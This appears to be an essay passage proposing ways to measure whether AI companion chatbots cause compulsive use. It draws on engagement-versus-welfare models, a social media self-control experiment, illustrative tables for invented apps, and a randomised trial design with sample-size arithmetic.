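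A bad score can mislead too. A possessive character might fail the test but do no harm to Ines, who is writing a detective story with it and can stop whenever she likes. A company can also improve its score by making the chatbot colder, but this can harm users in other ways. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

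More realistic conversations would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes deployment simulation, in which OpenAI randomly samples past ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that unacceptable mental health replies would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. In a check on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. This method gives a much better estimate of how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. But the real user never sees the rewritten reply, so the simulation can't show whether she would have logged off.

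### Why more engagement can mean less welfare

Companies have plenty of data about what users do next, but *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why it can mislead them. In the paper's model, each user has impulsive preferences, which often determine whether they carry on, and considered preferences, which determine whether they think the time was well spent. The platform in the model wants to serve the considered preferences but sees only behaviour, so it can go wrong even with good intentions.

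Suppose, as a simplification, that a user benefits only from the first *n* exchanges with a companion. Each of these is worth *v* to her on reflection and takes time *c*. Later exchanges take just as long but add nothing. Each time she could stop, she gives in to an urge to continue with probability *p*, so she stays for p/(1 − p) extra exchanges on average.

Engagement = n + p/(1 − p)

Considered welfare = n(v − c) − c × p/(1 − p)

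The numbers below are invented, with v = 3 and c = 1.

| Version of the companion | n | p | Exchanges per session | Considered welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| More worth talking about | 18 | 0.50 | 19 | 35 |
| Harder to leave | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| Harder still to leave | 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

The middle two versions produce identical engagement, but one nearly doubles the user's welfare and the other cuts it by about 40%. A company that compared versions by session length would rank these two equally and prefer the last version to both, even though the last version leaves the user worse off than having no companion. A user who foresaw this would delete the app, even though she values the first ten exchanges. Dan may be deleting the app on Sundays for this reason.

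Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that more engagement is good or bad depending on what the company changed to get it. Their model doesn't estimate how common the bad case is; that requires an experiment.

### Measuring self-control on social media

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song separated endorsed use from compulsive use in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomly varied two things.

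Some people were paid to use these apps less for about three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, since using less now makes people want less later.

Other people could set daily time limits on their own apps, with changes taking effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. A person who always used the apps exactly as much as she wanted would have no reason to restrict herself. Setting a limit low enough to reduce her use is therefore evidence that she expects to use the apps more than she thinks she should.

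The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps. The estimate is larger than the effect of the limits, partly because overuse strengthens the habit and so increases later use, and partly because people didn't fully foresee their lapses and set limits that were too loose. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits form. It is a share of minutes, so it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted.

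No one appears to have run the same experiment on AI companions, though the method would need little change. The figure might be lower, since many people use them only occasionally, or higher among people who talk to one every night.

### Six possible measures

The measures below all look for a conflict between what people do and what they want, or for signs that one is developing.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it fails |
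|---|---|---|
| Actual minus ideal minutes | Compare logs with the amount of use the person says would have been ideal | People may name a respectable number rather than a true one |
| Delayed endorsement | Ask several days later whether they approve of how they used the companion | Stigma lowers approval; attachment raises it |
| Failed attempts to cut back | Ask whether they tried to use it less in the past month, and what happened | Misses people who never try |
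| Uptake of binding limits | Offer a daily limit that they can't lift until the next day | Misses people who don't foresee their own lapses |
| Payment required to abstain | Find the smallest sum they would accept to give it up for a week | A high price can show great value as well as strong craving |
| Change in wanting relative to liking | Ask repeatedly how much they want to chat and how much they enjoyed it | Ratings are noisy, and enjoyment of anything new tends to fade |

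The gap between actual and ideal minutes is the easiest measure to understand, but averaging it across users can hide individual gaps, because a user who wants an hour less cancels out one who wants an hour more. The gap also measures disapproval better than it measures difficulty stopping. Maureen, who is housebound, might have no gap because she approves of her nightly conversations, yet she has tried to cut down three times and failed.

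Counting failed attempts to cut back can make a useful feature look harmful. If a new reminder prompts 100 more people to try to cut back and 40 succeed, the number of failures rises by 60 even though 40 people got what they wanted. An evaluation should report how many people tried as well as how many failed. It should also ask about their use of other chatbots.

The important measure for limits is how many people set one below their current use, since a three-hour limit means little for someone who chats for forty minutes. That count will include Dan if he knows himself well enough to set one, but after a year of Sundays he may still believe that this week will be different.

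The payment measure needs a procedure that rewards honesty. Each person could state the lowest payment they would accept to go a week without the companion, and a computer would then draw a random offer. If the offer is at least that much, they receive the amount offered and abstain for the week. Someone who asks for too much could miss an offer they would have liked, and someone who asks for too little could end up giving up the companion for less than a week of using it is worth to them.

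Asking users how much money they would want to give up the app for a week, starting either now or later, would help to separate value from craving. Dan might want $60 for the week starting tonight but only $15 for a week next month, which doesn't tempt him yet. Maureen might want $60 for either week. Dan's higher price for the week starting tonight suggests temptation, though it could also mean that he has had a terrible day and needs to talk to someone.

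The last measure follows the British trial, which sorted people by whether their ratings rose or fell, a method vulnerable to chance variation. Asking more often, at random times, would help, but a question like "Do you feel like talking to your companion?" also reminds people to open the app. Some participants should therefore get fewer questions, to show whether being asked changes their use.

### Two products with the same minutes

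Alder and Birch are invented companion apps, and all the figures here are invented too. An independent team surveys 1,000 users of each and links their answers to usage logs.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Users who return every day | 52% | 61% |
| Average ideal use per day | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Actual minus ideal | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
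| Tried to cut back in the past month | 120 users | 400 users |
| Tried and failed | 30 users | 240 users |
| Approve of last week's use, asked three days after it ended | 81% | 44% |

The apps tie on minutes and Birch does better on daily returns, so an investor who saw only the first two rows would probably prefer Birch. Alder does better on all the other rows. Two-thirds of the time people spend on Birch is beyond what they want to spend, compared with a ninth on Alder. Among all Birch users, 24% tried to cut back and failed, compared with 3% of Alder users.

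Alder's average gap of 5 minutes could still hide a serious problem. The average would be the same if 900 of its users spent exactly as long as they wanted and the other 100 spent 50 minutes a day more than they wanted. An evaluation should therefore publish the share of users with a large gap as well as the average.

The answers would also be harder to interpret if they disagreed. If 81% of Birch's users approved of their use despite the 30-minute gap, they might want to spend less time on it but not much mind, or many might have said 15 minutes because they thought a sensible person would. The team would have to interview some of them to find out, and I don't think any formula for combining the measures could replace those interviews.

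The survey can't show that Birch's design caused the trouble, even if the answers are clear, because Birch may attract people who already struggle to control their app use. For a company deciding whether to release a new version, the useful comparison is between two versions of Birch randomly assigned to similar users.

### What a full evaluation would look like

Testing could begin before release with simulated conversations, much as OpenAI does now. The simulated users should include someone who says goodbye, someone who says he wants to cut down, and someone who mentions that she has stopped seeing a friend. They should also include people like Owen, whose use is fine. A chatbot that keeps telling Owen to see a therapist should fail, because otherwise the test would reward coldness. A chatbot that passes could move on to a trial with real users, which would still be necessary.

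Next, the company would invite a random sample of users to join a panel. Members would agree to let researchers link their logs to short surveys, and those who stopped using the app would stay in the study. The researchers should pay members for answering questions and never for chatting, which would avoid the main weakness of the trials that required daily use.

The company would then randomly give some members the new version and others the old one for eight weeks. Members would know that their companion's manner might change, but not which version they had. Every two weeks, researchers would ask members how much they would ideally use the companion and whether they had tried to cut back. A few days after a randomly chosen week, they would also ask whether members endorsed their use that week. Near the end, researchers would offer everyone a binding limit on use, then follow up a month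 after the trial.

The trial has to last for weeks because some effects take that long to appear. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the warmth of a single conversation made no detectable difference to people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but a month of conversations did.

The researchers would publish the threshold for release before seeing any results. They might decide not to release the new version if it raises the share of users who try and fail to cut back by two percentage points or more. The whole plausible range of the estimated increase would have to be below that limit. A finding of "no statistically significant difference" wouldn't be enough, because a small or careless study will often find none even when a product has become much worse.

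If the usual failure rate is *p* and the largest acceptable increase is *d*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

This gives an 80% chance of passing when the versions are equally good. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.02, it comes to about 3,500 people in each group, which is large for an academic study but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

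Effects on subgroups are harder to measure. For the same precision in a group that makes up 5% of users, such as people who were already trying to quit, the researchers would need about 70,000 people in each half of the trial unless they recruited extra people from that group. They should recruit the extra people, since the harm may fall on a small group, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. They should also choose the subgroups beforehand, because anyone who looks through fifty of them afterwards will probably find one that appears to have been harmed and one that appears to have benefited, both by chance.

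Companies already give people versions that could make them more dependent whenever they release an update or test one on some users. A trial like this may seem wrong because it carries the same risk, but it would add consent, follow-up and a rule for stopping early if one group did clearly worse.

### Objections

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A company could shrink the gap between actual and ideal minutes by persuading users to raise their ideal, perhaps with a message that most people chat for an hour a day. It could also hide the binding limit in a menu and report that hardly anyone needed it. Using several measures makes this harder, since a trick that improves one may worsen another or leave it unchanged. Outside researchers could also keep some questions secret until the trial is over, though neither safeguard removes the problem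 completely.

Bias in users' answers is easier to deal with. If a companion asks, "Are you happy with how much we talk?", some users will say yes to spare its feelings, and others will want to please it. A researcher should ask the question outside the app and promise that neither the character nor the company will see individual answers. To measure the bias, researchers could randomly assign some users to answer the companion and the rest to answer a neutral survey.

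Privacy is a more serious worry. A record showing that someone tried four times to leave an AI girlfriend could be very damaging if it leaked. For most of these measures, researchers need only session times and survey answers, not conversations. An independent body could hold this data and delete it after a fixed period. A voluntary panel of several thousand people is far less intrusive than scanning everybody's messages for signs of addiction. But people with the most to hide are the least likely to join, so better privacy would also make the results more accurate.

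The measures mostly rely on the user's own standard, which partly answers the objection that they are paternalistic because adults can decide for themselves how to spend an evening. They would count 45 minutes a day as excessive for someone who wanted 15 but not for someone who wanted 40. The threshold also applies to a version of the product, so nobody would take Maureen's Replika away because other people had trouble with theirs. Deciding how much harm to a minority justifies changing a product that most users like is still paternalistic, but a company makes that choice whether or not it measures anything.

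The hardest objection to answer may be that companies have little reason to publish the results. Suppose Birch adds an optional limit, average use falls from 45 minutes to 28, and the gap between actual and ideal use falls from 30 minutes to 13. If Birch earns its revenue from adverts, it could lose more than a third of it by helping users cut back as they wanted. A company that disclosed that 24% of its users had tried and failed to cut back would also give material to journalists and to the states now suing OpenAI, and rivals that disclosed nothing could look better.

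Some companies might still publish results to earn trust, as OpenAI does with its reply scores, but those scores are mostly above 0.9, so OpenAI risks little by publishing them. It would be fairer to require every large company to report the same measures on the same date, perhaps as part of California's coming risk assessments.

Finally, a captured user such as Leah, who judges her year by her companion's level, would make the product look better on nearly every measure. Hiding the level from a random half of users might reveal some cases like hers. It wouldn't identify a user whose companion had taught him to expect constant agreement, because there is no score to hide. For these users, the evaluation could show that they felt no inner conflict about their use, but not that it was good for them.

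### What is feasible now

Most parts of such an evaluation already exist. OpenAI simulates difficult users and replays real conversations before release. It also tests new models on live users, though the results it reported for GPT-5.6 concern the chatbot's replies. At very little cost, a company could add two survey questions to a live test of its next update, asking how much people would ideally use the chatbot and whether they have tried to cut back.

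Independent researchers could start without a company's help. They could recruit companion users, record their screen time with permission, and offer them limits and payments as Allcott and colleagues did. This would give the first decent estimate of how much companion use comes from self-control problems. Only the companies can randomise versions of ChatGPT or Replika, but researchers could randomise versions of an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did, and let people use it as much or as little as they liked.

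Agreeing on a threshold will take longer, because nobody yet knows how often users normally try and fail to cut back, or how far their actual use normally is from their ideal use. The first few evaluations should probably publish their results without an industry-wide pass mark. A company could still commit in advance not to release a version that does clearly worse than its last one, because that requires no agreement about how much compulsive use is acceptable.
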